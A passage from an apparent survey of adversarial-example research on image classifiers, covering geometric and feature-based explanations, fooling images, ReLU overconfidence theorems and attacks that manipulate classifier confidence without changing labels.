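Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, applied the idea to a much smaller set, the inputs that a classifier gets wrong. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√n, or 0.045 for n = 500. If a classifier is wrong about every point whose first coordinate exceeds 0.104, those points make up about 1% of the sphere under a normal approximation. Most other points have a first coordinate near 0, so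 they lie only about 0.1 from an error.

This cap is the best case for the classifier, since an older theorem proves that no other set of the same size is further from a random point on average. For an error set E, the average distance d(E) is therefore at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The formula applies to every model, however it was trained. To double the distance from 0.104 to 0.208, a model would have to lower its error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

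Gilmer and colleagues tested this on the artificial task of telling points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. PGD still found errors while keeping each point on its own sphere, so that its true class could not change. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to an error was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. At an error rate of one in ten million, the formula allows an average distance of at most about 0.23, so the network was close to the best possible.

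Adversarial examples are avoidable even here, because the formula sets a limit only for models that make errors. Gilmer and colleagues found that a network whose hidden units square their inputs learned to separate the spheres perfectly when given unlimited training data.

The argument also assumes that the data spread evenly over the sphere, but handwritten digits vary a great deal in a few directions and hardly at all in most others. Gilmer and colleagues made a cut across the direction in which MNIST digits vary most and treated the digits beyond it as errors. This error set contained 1% of the digits, and the average distance from a digit to the set was 6.59. When they cut across a direction with little variation, a set containing only 0.01% of the digits was at an average distance of 0.084. A real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at a distance of 1.3. Its errors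 could have been about five times as far away, so the shape of the data did not force them to be so close.

Image networks also differ from models on the spheres, which can become much more robust only by making fewer errors. Adversarial training has made image networks far more robust while lowering their accuracy on ordinary pictures. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) likewise argues from concentration of measure, but any such result depends on the distribution it assumes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, says concentration alone is probably not enough to explain adversarial examples in practice.

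Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, also appeal to high dimensions, but they place the errors off the thin surface that they assume real images occupy within the space of all possible pixel values. Training determines the labels on this surface but does little to constrain them at nearby points off it, and there are many directions in which to leave it. Suppose that x₁ is −1 for one class and 1 for the other, while x₂ is always 0. The rule x₁ + 10x₂ > 0 then classifies the data as well as the rule x₁ > 0. A change of just over 0.1 in x₂ can change the first rule's label, while the simpler rule requires a change of more than 1 in x₁. Tanay and Griffin proposed the same mechanism, in which adversarial examples appear as the decision boundary tilts towards the surface that holds the data.

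### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Most of these explanations treat adversarial examples as a flaw in the classifier. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks learn faint patterns that help predict the class, and that attackers alter these patterns. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, labelled 1 and −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, where y is the label of picture x. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes y · f(x) as small as the budget allows. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust.

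Training a classifier only for accuracy favours non-robust features when they improve accuracy. Suppose measurements A and B average 1 and 0.1 for one class and −1 and −0.1 for the other. Within each class, they are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 for A and 0.05 for B. The most accurate rule takes the sign of A + 40B and is right 98.7% of the time. The average input is 0.125 from this rule's boundary in the L2 norm, and the shortest path to the boundary changes almost only B. If the rule uses A alone, the average distance to the boundary rises to 1, but accuracy falls to 84%. Ilyas and colleagues analyse data of this kind and trace the vulnerability to a mismatch between the scale on which the data vary and the norm that limits the attacker.

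Their main experiment tests whether a network can learn from such features alone:

1. They trained an ordinary network on labelled pictures.
2. For each training picture, they chose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule based on the true class.
3. They altered the picture slightly so that the network assigned it to the target class.
4. They replaced the picture's label with the target class, so a picture that people see as a dog might now have the label "cat".
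5. They trained a new network on these pictures only and tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

The table gives the new network's accuracy on the unaltered test pictures. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
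| Altered, target from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test because, if every dog is labelled "cat", a network can fit the training set by recognising dogs in the usual way. It will then call ordinary dogs "cat" and be wrong almost every time. The network trained under the fixed rule still reached 43.7%, so it must have learned a good deal from the added patterns.

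Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training picture, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network computed nearly the same final-layer features for both. A network trained in the ordinary way on the resulting pictures had some robustness to attacks. When they used a standard network to make the pictures instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

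If the patterns belong to the data, separately trained networks should learn many of the same ones, and attacks should transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on relabelled pictures made with one standard network. The standard network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures. Five designs are a small sample, but this account predicts the result, and Szegedy's pocket explanation gives no reason to expect it.

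Several researchers published replies to Ilyas and colleagues in *Distill* in 2019. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and showed that a network cannot learn a good classifier from them, so at least some adversarial examples are not useful features. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples. Goh found that the altered pictures also contain traces of robust features, from which a network can gain a little accuracy when the targets are random. These traces cannot explain the result when the targets follow a fixed rule, because the robust features then point to the wrong class.

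Goh also pointed out that the definition is too broad. Mixing a useful robust feature with a fragile one that predicts nothing can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues agree that their definition allows this, but argue that if all non-robust features were such mixtures, a network trained on relabelled pictures would not have worked on ordinary ones.

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks whether useful non-robust features are real properties of the things in the pictures. He argues that they could also be artefacts, a third possibility besides signal and noise. A lens flare in a photograph reliably shows where a bright light was, but it comes from the lens as much as from the scene. Some birds, however, see real differences in plumage that people cannot. So neither a pattern's invisibility to people nor its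 usefulness for prediction is enough to determine whether it is a real property of the thing pictured.

Buckner suggests checking whether very different methods find the same feature, and whether changing the feature changes the thing it predicts. The transfer results are only weak evidence on the first test, because the networks learned from similar pictures by similar methods. If one camera had taken most of the dog photographs, every network might learn to use that camera's faint sensor pattern, and attacks on the pattern would transfer even though it has nothing to do with dogs.

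### Features that share dimensions

Two recent studies look for the cause in the way networks store information. Here a feature is a direction in a layer's output, and the layer represents a picture as a sum of these directions, h = Σ a_i v_i, where a_i is the strength of feature i and v_i is a vector of length 1. If the layer has more features than dimensions, their directions cannot all be at right angles. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. To read off feature j, the next layer takes the dot product of h with v_j:

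v_j · h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j · v_i)

The first term is the feature's own strength, and the sum is interference from the others.

Suppose 1,600 features share 400 dimensions, and any two overlap by 0.05 or −0.05. If an ordinary picture activates ten of them with strength 1, the interference with another feature is typically about 0.16, because the positive and negative terms partly cancel. An attacker who could shift all 1,600 strengths by 0.025, each in the direction that helps the attack, would add 1,600 × 0.05 × 0.025 = 2 to the interference. As in the linear account, many small changes add up, but here they are changes to features that may be unrelated to the attacker's target. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, note that a network can learn negative biases that suppress ordinary interference, but an attacker can make the sum large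 enough to overcome them.

They tested the idea on small models that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. The rarer each feature is in the training data, the more features such a model packs into each dimension. Across 30 models, vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the models arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in one comparison the robust model had about half the interference of the ordinary one. Many robust models resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

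To study a real network, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, adversarially trained with different budgets. They estimated superposition indirectly by training sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's output from a few features at a time and should be less accurate when there is more superposition. The autoencoders rebuilt the outputs of the more robust networks more accurately. Pictures altered by PGD also activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as ordinary pictures did.

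Gorton and Lewis write that they know of no reason other than reduced superposition why robust training would make a network easier for an autoencoder to rebuild, but the non-robust features account suggests one. A network that has learned to ignore faint patterns has fewer features to represent, so the autoencoder has less to rebuild. Superposition may also fall, but as a by-product. Telling the two explanations apart would require changing superposition directly to see whether robustness changed too, which Gorton and Lewis admit they have no way to do in a real network.

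Stevinson and colleagues (2026) built a task in which they could. Each input contains numbers that serve as evidence for k classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input into m dimensions, h = W_e x, and computes the logits z_c = w_c · h from these. To make class k overtake class j, an attacker has to raise

z_k − z_j = (w_k − w_j) · W_e x

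Under an L2 budget, the best change is therefore proportional to W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j). It also changes the evidence for a third class i in proportion to v_i · (w_k − w_j), where v_i is the direction in which the network stores class i. If v_i is perpendicular to both w_k and w_j, the evidence for class i doesn't change.

The changes that PGD found had a cosine similarity to the predicted change of 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in ten and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30, compared with about 0 for random directions. These values are weaker evidence than they seem, because the predicted change is the gradient of a linear function and PGD follows gradients, so the two would nearly agree whatever had shaped the weights. The control experiment, in which the network had as many dimensions as classes, is better evidence. In it, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples,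 because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one.

The task also shows how transfer could arise. Rotating all the stored directions together leaves their dot products unchanged, so two networks with the same arrangement have the same best attacks. Stevinson and colleagues controlled how similar the arrangements were by changing which inputs tended to be active together. With independent inputs, each network arranged its classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Linking the inputs in pairs raised the transfer rate to 33%. When every class was linked to its neighbours in a ring, the arrangements were almost identical and 98% of attacks transferred.

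They then trained vision transformers, a type of image network, on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. For each successful attack, they compared its effect on the logits with the effect that the class directions predicted, leaving out the original and target classes. The correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional network was also much less accurate, at 58.7% compared with 89.3%. In networks without a narrow layer, strong weight decay reduced the number of dimensions mainly used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

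Attacks still succeeded on the networks with low correlations, so interference between classes in the last layer cannot be the main reason those networks were vulnerable. Superposition in earlier layers might be the main reason, but Stevinson and colleagues mostly studied the last layer, where the class directions are known. They claim that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

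### Which accounts can be true together

Several of these accounts explain different things and can be true at once. In the example with measurements A and B, small changes add up because the classifier is linear, and training gives B a large weight because it is a useful but non-robust feature. Superposition can make a network even more fragile. The argument about spheres is harder to combine with the rest for real images, since it predicts a link between error rate and robustness that image networks do not show.

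Barati and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples exist because a network can approach the right answer at every point but much more slowly at some points than at others, so some errors remain even when the error rate is tiny. They illustrate this with polynomials that oscillate between their training points, and concede that the idea does not explain why adversarial examples transfer between network designs.

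The non-robust features and superposition accounts differ on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to the data and the norm that limits the attacker. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features share its dimensions. One could test between these accounts by giving a network enough usable dimensions that features don't have to share them, without changing the training data. If attacks with the same budget worked just as well, superposition would not be the cause. Making the layers wider would not be a fair test on its own, because a wide network may use only a few of its dimensions, as the weight-decay experiment showed.

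The relabelling experiment does not settle this dispute. Gorton and Lewis explain its result by arguing that attacks activate combinations of useful features that a new network can learn from. Nakkiran's non-transferable examples might come from interference specific to one network, like the attacks in the task with independent inputs.

Transfer between image networks would be a better test. If the superposition account is right, attacks should transfer most between networks that arrange their features alike, whereas if the non-robust features account is right, they should transfer most to networks that learn well from the first network's relabelled pictures. Each group of researchers found the pattern it expected, but in different experiments. Measuring both on the same networks would show which better predicts transfer.

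An attack restricted to realistic images could distinguish between the two geometric accounts. If errors lie beside the surface of real images, as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue, such an attack should need much larger changes. In Gilmer's experiments with spheres, PGD found nearby errors without leaving the spheres the data came from. Stevinson and colleagues expect attacks that exploit superposition to leave the surface of real images, because these attacks combine features in ways that real images do not. They also point out that an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change, so removing one cause may only expose another.

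## High confidence on inputs unlike the training data

The attacks described so far make slight changes to an ordinary picture, but a classifier can also fail on an input that shows nothing. Given television static, for example, it should spread its probability evenly over the classes, yet many networks give nearly all of it to one class. Such inputs, known as fooling images or rubbish-class inputs, are not adversarial examples in the sense used so far, because they have no clean original and no perturbation budget, but they get past a confidence threshold just as well.

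### Evolving images from static

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images for AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, and for LeNet, a small network that misclassified 0.94% of MNIST test digits. They had hoped the images would be recognisable.

Their evolutionary algorithm keeps the highest-scoring image so far for each class. At each step it picks one of these images, alters it at random and runs the result through the network. The new image replaces the current best for any class in which it scores higher. The search uses only the network's outputs.

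Nguyen and colleagues encoded images in two ways. A direct encoding stores a separate number for every pixel value, and the results look like static. An indirect encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, so the results tend to be symmetrical or repetitive.

With either encoding, LeNet's median confidence was 99.99% after 200 generations, though the images looked nothing like digits. On AlexNet, the direct encoding reached a median of 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 of the 1,000 classes had images with at least 99% confidence. The CPPN encoding reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on photographs it classified correctly was 86.7%, so a threshold high enough to reject half the CPPN images would also have rejected more than half of those photographs.

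Many CPPN images contained a feature typical of their class, such as the red stitching of a baseball. Removing extra copies of a repeated element often slightly lowered the network's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned parts and textures more than the overall structure of objects.

Some images also fooled networks that had not been used to evolve them. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64.4% of the images evolved using either one, but both were at least 99% confident for only 6.1%. GoogLeNet and AlexNet agreed on about a fifth of the images.

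In a third method, gradient ascent, Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet picture plus faint noise and changed it along the gradient of one class's probability until that probability reached 99.99%. The resulting images were also mostly unrecognisable.

Later networks have the same weakness. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the experiments on AlexNet, the later convolutional network ResNet-50, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. With about six times as many queries per class as the original experiment, the direct encoding reached a median confidence of 99.91% on AlexNet, so the 2014 figure was low because the search was short. Their own method, SPOOF, is simpler. It starts from a black image, repeatedly sets one randomly chosen colour value to a random level, and keeps each change that raises the target class's confidence. After 50,000 tries per class,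 the median confidence was between 96.9% and 99.6% on the three networks, with fewer than 4% of the pixels changed.

*Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) presents images, each of which CLIP matches strongly to many captions, such as the titles of famous artworks. Blurring or cropping parts of these images can weaken the match.

### Retraining on fooling images

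Retraining LeNet with fooling images in a class of their own did not stop new ones from fooling it. Nguyen and colleagues retrained the network 15 times, each time adding images that had fooled the latest version. Its median confidence on newly evolved images fell to 73% in one round and 76% in another, but returned to over 97% in the round after each drop. It was 99.15% at the end, when about a quarter of the training images were fooling images.

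On ImageNet, retraining with an added class for fooling images reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The new class had 9,000 images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class. The retrained network also assigned to this class 45 of 70 recognisable CPPN pictures that people had bred on a website. It had therefore learned to detect the style of CPPN images, which gives little protection against other kinds of fooling images.

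Gupta and colleagues had less success. The table shows the median confidence of fooling images before and after retraining. SPOOF had three times as many tries against the retrained networks.

| Network | CPPN | Direct encoding | SPOOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.8% → 84.0% | 99.9% → 99.7% | 96.9% → 97.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.6% → 60.1% | 79.5% → 2.6% | 98.0% → 99.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.5% → 75.4% | 99.5% → 100.0% | 99.6% → 100.0% |

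Retraining made a large difference only for ResNet-50 with the direct encoding. AlexNet improved only slightly against CPPN images, whereas it had improved greatly in 2014. This may be because Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned an existing network, while Nguyen and colleagues trained a new one with a deliberately oversized fooling class.

### Random noise is often enough

Goodfellow and colleagues replied within weeks that evolution was not needed to produce such inputs. They drew 10,000 inputs of Gaussian noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each of the 784 pixels, and counted an error whenever a network gave any digit a probability above 50%. The last column gives the average confidence on these errors.

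| Model | Data | Error rate on noise | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network, softmax output | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network, separate sigmoid per class | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The softmax regression result shows that the problem also occurs outside deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute it to linearity. A linear score keeps growing in the direction of its weights, so it tends to be most extreme far from the training data.

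The MNIST noise was far from the training data. About two thirds of the values drawn from this distribution fall outside the valid range of 0 to 1, and the typical L2 norm is 28, as large as that of an entirely white image. The 98.35% figure therefore applies to inputs that are not valid images.

Noise alone also gives the attacker no choice of class. The CIFAR-10 network labelled about half of its false positives "frog" and none of them "airplane". To get a chosen class i, Goodfellow and colleagues add one gradient step to a noise sample x:

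x_fool = x + ε∇ₓp(y = i | x)

The step directly raises the probability of class i. If it fails, the attacker draws new noise and tries again. One try was always enough for frogs and trucks. Airplanes were the hardest class, with a success rate of 24.7% per try, so they took about four tries on average. The success rate over all ten classes was 75.3%.

This shows that evolution was unnecessary for small problems. It is weaker evidence about ImageNet, where, as Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge, a step towards one class may instead raise the network's confidence in one of the 999 others. They also counted an image as a success at only 50% confidence, while Nguyen and colleagues aimed for near certainty. Their one-step method needs the network's gradient, and evolution does not. However, Goodfellow and colleagues were probably right that the elaborate patterns in the evolved images came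 from the encoding, since SPOOF's nearly black images fool the same kinds of network without such patterns.

Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a maxout network to make no errors on Gaussian noise, without reducing its accuracy on ordinary digits. A single gradient sign step applied to a noise sample could still fool it.

### Networks that respond only near their training data

Radial basis function (RBF) networks behaved quite differently, with an error rate of 0% on the same noise. In the simplest form, with a single stored centre μ, the probability of a class is

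p(y = 1 | x) = exp(−γ‖x − μ‖²)

where γ sets how quickly the response fades. With γ = 1, the probability is 37% at a distance of 1 from the centre, 1.8% at a distance of 2 and 0.01% at a distance of 3. However far the input moves away, the probability only gets smaller.

FGSM with ε = 0.25 made a shallow RBF network misclassify 55.4% of MNIST digits, but the network's average confidence on these mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test digits. (A ten-class softmax's top score cannot fall below 10%, so this network must score each digit separately.) Even a low confidence threshold would have caught most of the errors. This was a mild test, though, because FGSM is designed only to lower the correct digit's score. An attacker who moved the image towards another digit's centre might have produced more confident mistakes.

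RBF networks generalise poorly, so they were not widely adopted. A unit that responds to one point in pixel space does not recognise the same digit when it is shifted or slanted differently. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deep versions, but every model that resisted the attacks had a high error rate on its training data. A likely reason is that the response is almost flat far from a centre, so the gradients there are too small for effective training.

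### Why scaling an input raises confidence

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, turned the linear explanation into a theorem. The linear pieces of a ReLU network are finitely many regions of the input space with flat sides. In region l, the logits are

f(x) = V_l x + a_l

Each row of the matrix V_l gives the slopes of one class's logit. The theorem requires that no region has two identical rows. Then for almost every input x, there is a class k such that

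p_k(αx) → 1 as α → ∞

In other words, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes the network as confident as one likes. The proof has four steps:

1. As α grows, αx moves along a straight line away from the origin. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and come back to it. There are finitely many regions, so the line eventually stays in one of them for good.
2. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is row k of the matrix.
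3. One class has the largest slope v_k · x. A tie between classes k and j would require (v_k − v_j) · x = 0. Since the rows differ, this holds only on a flat slice of the input space with zero volume, hence the word "almost".
4. The lead of class k over any other class j is α(v_k − v_j) · x + a_k − a_j, which grows without limit. The confidence is 1/(1 + Σ exp(−lead)), so it tends to 1.

A small network that classifies inputs as cats or dogs shows the effect. It has two inputs and two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂). The cat logit is h₁ and the dog logit is h₂. The table shows what happens as the input (0.4, 0.3) is scaled up.

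| α | h₁ (cat) | h₂ (dog) | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | dog | 52.5% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | cat | 55.0% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | cat | 88.1% |
| 10 | 6 | 1 | cat | 99.3% |
| 20 | 13 | 2 | cat | 99.998% |

The first unit switches on at α = 1.43. Beyond that point, the line stays in the same region and the cat's lead is 0.6α − 1.

When the condition fails, the same network's confidence can stay at 50%. For the input (−2, 1), both units are off at every scale, so both logits stay at zero. Hein and colleagues thought this hardly imaginable for a normally trained network, but it can happen in a specially trained one. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) followed 100 outward paths for several CIFAR-10 networks. The average confidence approached its maximum for all but two networks, both designed to detect unusual inputs. In one of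 the two, the units feeding the last layer were off in every distant region examined.

Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant to make a network less confident, cannot prevent the effect. In the example, dividing by 10 means the input has to move about ten times as far to reach the same confidence. A confidence threshold fails for the same reason.

RBF networks satisfy the opposite theorem. Suppose such a network has K classes and computes its logits as weighted sums of RBF units centred on the training points, and then applies a softmax. Hein and colleagues prove that every probability lies within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

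r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

where A is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, every probability is between 9% and 11% at any distance beyond 2.64.

### Where the theorem stops

Pixel values have a maximum. If that maximum is 1 and the brightest value in a picture is 0.8, the attacker can multiply the picture by at most 1.25. Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not cover what happens within the valid range.

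The median factor by which uniform noise had to be multiplied to reach 99.9% confidence was 1.5 on MNIST, 8.1 on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Resetting every value above 1 to 1 made the inputs valid images again, and at least 98.7% of these still received over 95% confidence. Many were almost blank, since a factor of 28.1 pushes about 96% of the values to the maximum.

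A gradient attack can reach the same confidence without scaling. Hein and colleagues made blurred noise images within the valid range. An ordinary MNIST network gave these images an average confidence of 46%, and PGD with a budget of 0.3 raised that average to 100% (rounded). Their training method ACET, covered with the other detector defences, lowers confidence around such noise.

The theorem also depends on the network's design. Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the values by ten doesn't change the result. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded for every input, if gradient descent has trained the network to convergence. This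 condition is necessary because other weights that fit the training data equally well can make the outputs arbitrarily large.

A network with bounded logits can still be highly confident. With two classes, a logit lead of 10 gives a softmax confidence of 99.995%. ViT-B/16 uses layer normalisation throughout, yet Gupta and colleagues found it the easiest of their three networks to fool by changing individual pixels.

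Another approach averages the predictions over many plausible settings of the weights. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes the overconfidence mainly to the use of a single setting. Suppose the cat's lead grows with α at a rate that is normally distributed over the plausible settings, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The rate is then positive for 97.7% of the settings, so far from the data the averaged confidence approaches 97.7% instead of 100%. This limit is below 100% but need not be close to an even split, as *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) notes.

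### An extra class that wins far away

Adding a class for rubbish does not by itself escape the theorem. If its logit is linear like the others, the class with the steepest slope still wins far from the data, and that may be "cat". Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, a paper first released in 2023, make the extra logit grow faster than the rest. Their method, PreLoad, computes it from the squares of the last layer's features h:

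z_{K+1} = Σ_i w_i h_i² + b, with every w_i > 0

The extra class's logit grows with the squares of the features, while the ordinary logits grow at most in proportion to the features. Rashid and colleagues prove that, as a result, no original class can approach 100% confidence as the input is scaled up. For ReLU networks, under a condition similar to that of Hein and colleagues, the extra class eventually has the highest confidence when the input is scaled up in almost any direction.

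In the cat and dog example, let the extra logit be 0.1(h₁² + h₂²) − 2. The probability of "cat" is still 98.0% at α = 10, but it falls to 9.1% at α = 20 and to practically zero at α = 30. The guarantee holds in the limit, but it does not give the distance at which the extra class becomes the most probable.

Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on 300,000 unrelated pictures. They compared PreLoad with a standard network and with a network that had an ordinary extra class trained on the same pictures. The table gives the share of unusual inputs that each method accepted when set to accept 95% of normal inputs. The scaled noise is uniform noise multiplied by 10,000.

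| Training data | Unusual inputs | Standard network | Ordinary extra class | PreLoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Scaled noise | 100% | 20.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 pictures | 58.8% | 26.5% | 27.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 pictures | 79.2% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 32.1% | 17.0% | 29.7% |

PreLoad rejected all the scaled noise. The 20.0% for the ordinary extra class is an average over five training runs, and its error margin of 20 points is consistent with one run failing completely and four working. Squaring the features did not help in these tests on inputs closer to the training data. The improvement on CIFAR-100 pictures must come from the unrelated training pictures, since the ordinary extra class did equally well. When trained on CIFAR-100, PreLoad accepted four out of five CIFAR-10 pictures, slightly more than the standard network did. Some errors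 on letters are unavoidable because a handwritten O can look exactly like a zero.

The proofs also do not cover attacks that stay within the pixel range. Such an attack can use gradients to lower the extra class's logit while raising the logit for "cat". Rashid and colleagues leave training on such perturbed inputs to future work.

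## Attacks that change confidence but not the label

An attacker can control which predictions a confidence gate accepts by raising or lowering their confidence, without changing any labels. The model's accuracy stays the same, so someone who monitors only accuracy won't notice the attack.

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) gives the example of a company that lends to the applicants its model is most confident will repay. An attacker who wants to bankrupt the company can raise the model's confidence in applicants it wrongly predicts will repay, and lower its confidence in those it correctly predicts will repay. This is more effective than flipping labels, which the company might notice because accuracy would drop. An applicant whose label was flipped would also often be just across the decision boundary, where confidence is low, and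 so be refused anyway.

Lowering a classifier's confidence can also do damage when the label doesn't change, because it sends easy cases to human reviewers. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration Under Adversarial Attacks*, note that a careful operator monitors calibration as well as accuracy and may withdraw a model whose calibration suddenly worsens. An attacker who wants the system shut down could therefore try to worsen its calibration.

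### Reversing the ranking

Galil and El-Yaniv call their method ACE, for Attack on Confidence Estimation. Let κ(x) be the model's confidence in the label it predicts for picture x. The attacker does the following:

1. Ask the target model for its label and compare it with the true one.
2. Compute η = sign(∇κ(x)), the direction that raises the confidence. A white-box attacker uses the target's own gradient, and a black-box attacker uses a group of substitute models.
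3. If the label is right, move to x − εη, which lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, move to x + εη, which raises it.
4. Check the target's label for the new picture. If it has changed, halve ε and repeat step 3. After 15 failures, give up and return the original picture.

ACE takes the same step as FGSM, but with the confidence in place of the loss. An ordinary attack fails if it does not push the input across the decision boundary, but ACE does some damage as soon as one wrong prediction rises above a correct one in confidence.

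In a hypothetical example, a classifier gets four of five predictions right. The attacker lowers the confidence of the four correct predictions and raises that of the wrong one, first by 0.1 and then by 0.2.

| Prediction | Original confidence | Shift of 0.1 | Shift of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Correct | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Correct | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
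| Wrong | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

Accuracy is 80% in every column. A gate with a threshold of 0.7 originally accepts the four correct predictions and rejects the wrong one. After the larger shift, it accepts two predictions, one of which is wrong.

Galil and El-Yaniv measure the damage with the risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of predictions that a gate accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverages. Before the attack, accepting the most confident of the five predictions, then the top two, and so on gives risks of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 20%, so the AURC is 4%. It rises to 16% after the smaller shift and 46% after the larger one.

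### Close to the worst case on ImageNet

Suppose a model has an error rate of e and is more confident in every wrong prediction than in any correct one. A gate with coverage c then has a risk of 100% when c is at most e, and e/c when c is larger. Averaging this risk over all coverages gives an AURC of e(1 − ln e), the highest possible without changing a label. A random ranking would give an AURC of e.

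The table compares this limit with results from 50,000 ImageNet images at ε = 0.005. The black-box attacker used a group of ten ResNet50 networks as the substitute model.

| Network | Error rate | AURC, no attack | Black-box | White-box | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 24.0% | 7.0% | 43.7% | 55.5% | 58.2% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 22.3% | 6.9% | 18.5% | 55.3% | 55.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 28.2% | 9.0% | 23.7% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
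| DenseNet161 | 22.9% | 6.7% | 21.0% | 52.2% | 56.6% |
| VGG16 | 26.5% | 8.1% | 20.8% | 57.2% | 61.7% |

With full access to the model, a single gradient step almost completely reversed the confidence ranking. Almost all of the 20% of EfficientNetB0's predictions with the highest confidence were wrong. The black-box attack was much weaker, except against ResNet50, which had the same design as the substitute models. It left the other four rankings slightly better than random. Raising the budget to 0.05, about 13 grey levels, made all five rankings worse than random.

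The white-box changes were on average smaller than one grey level, the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. A budget of 0.005 is 1.3 grey levels, and the halvings reduced the average step to about half a level. In an 8-bit file, a step halved once rounds up to a full level, which may flip the label, and a step halved twice rounds down to zero. An attacker who has to submit 8-bit files would therefore do less damage than the table suggests.

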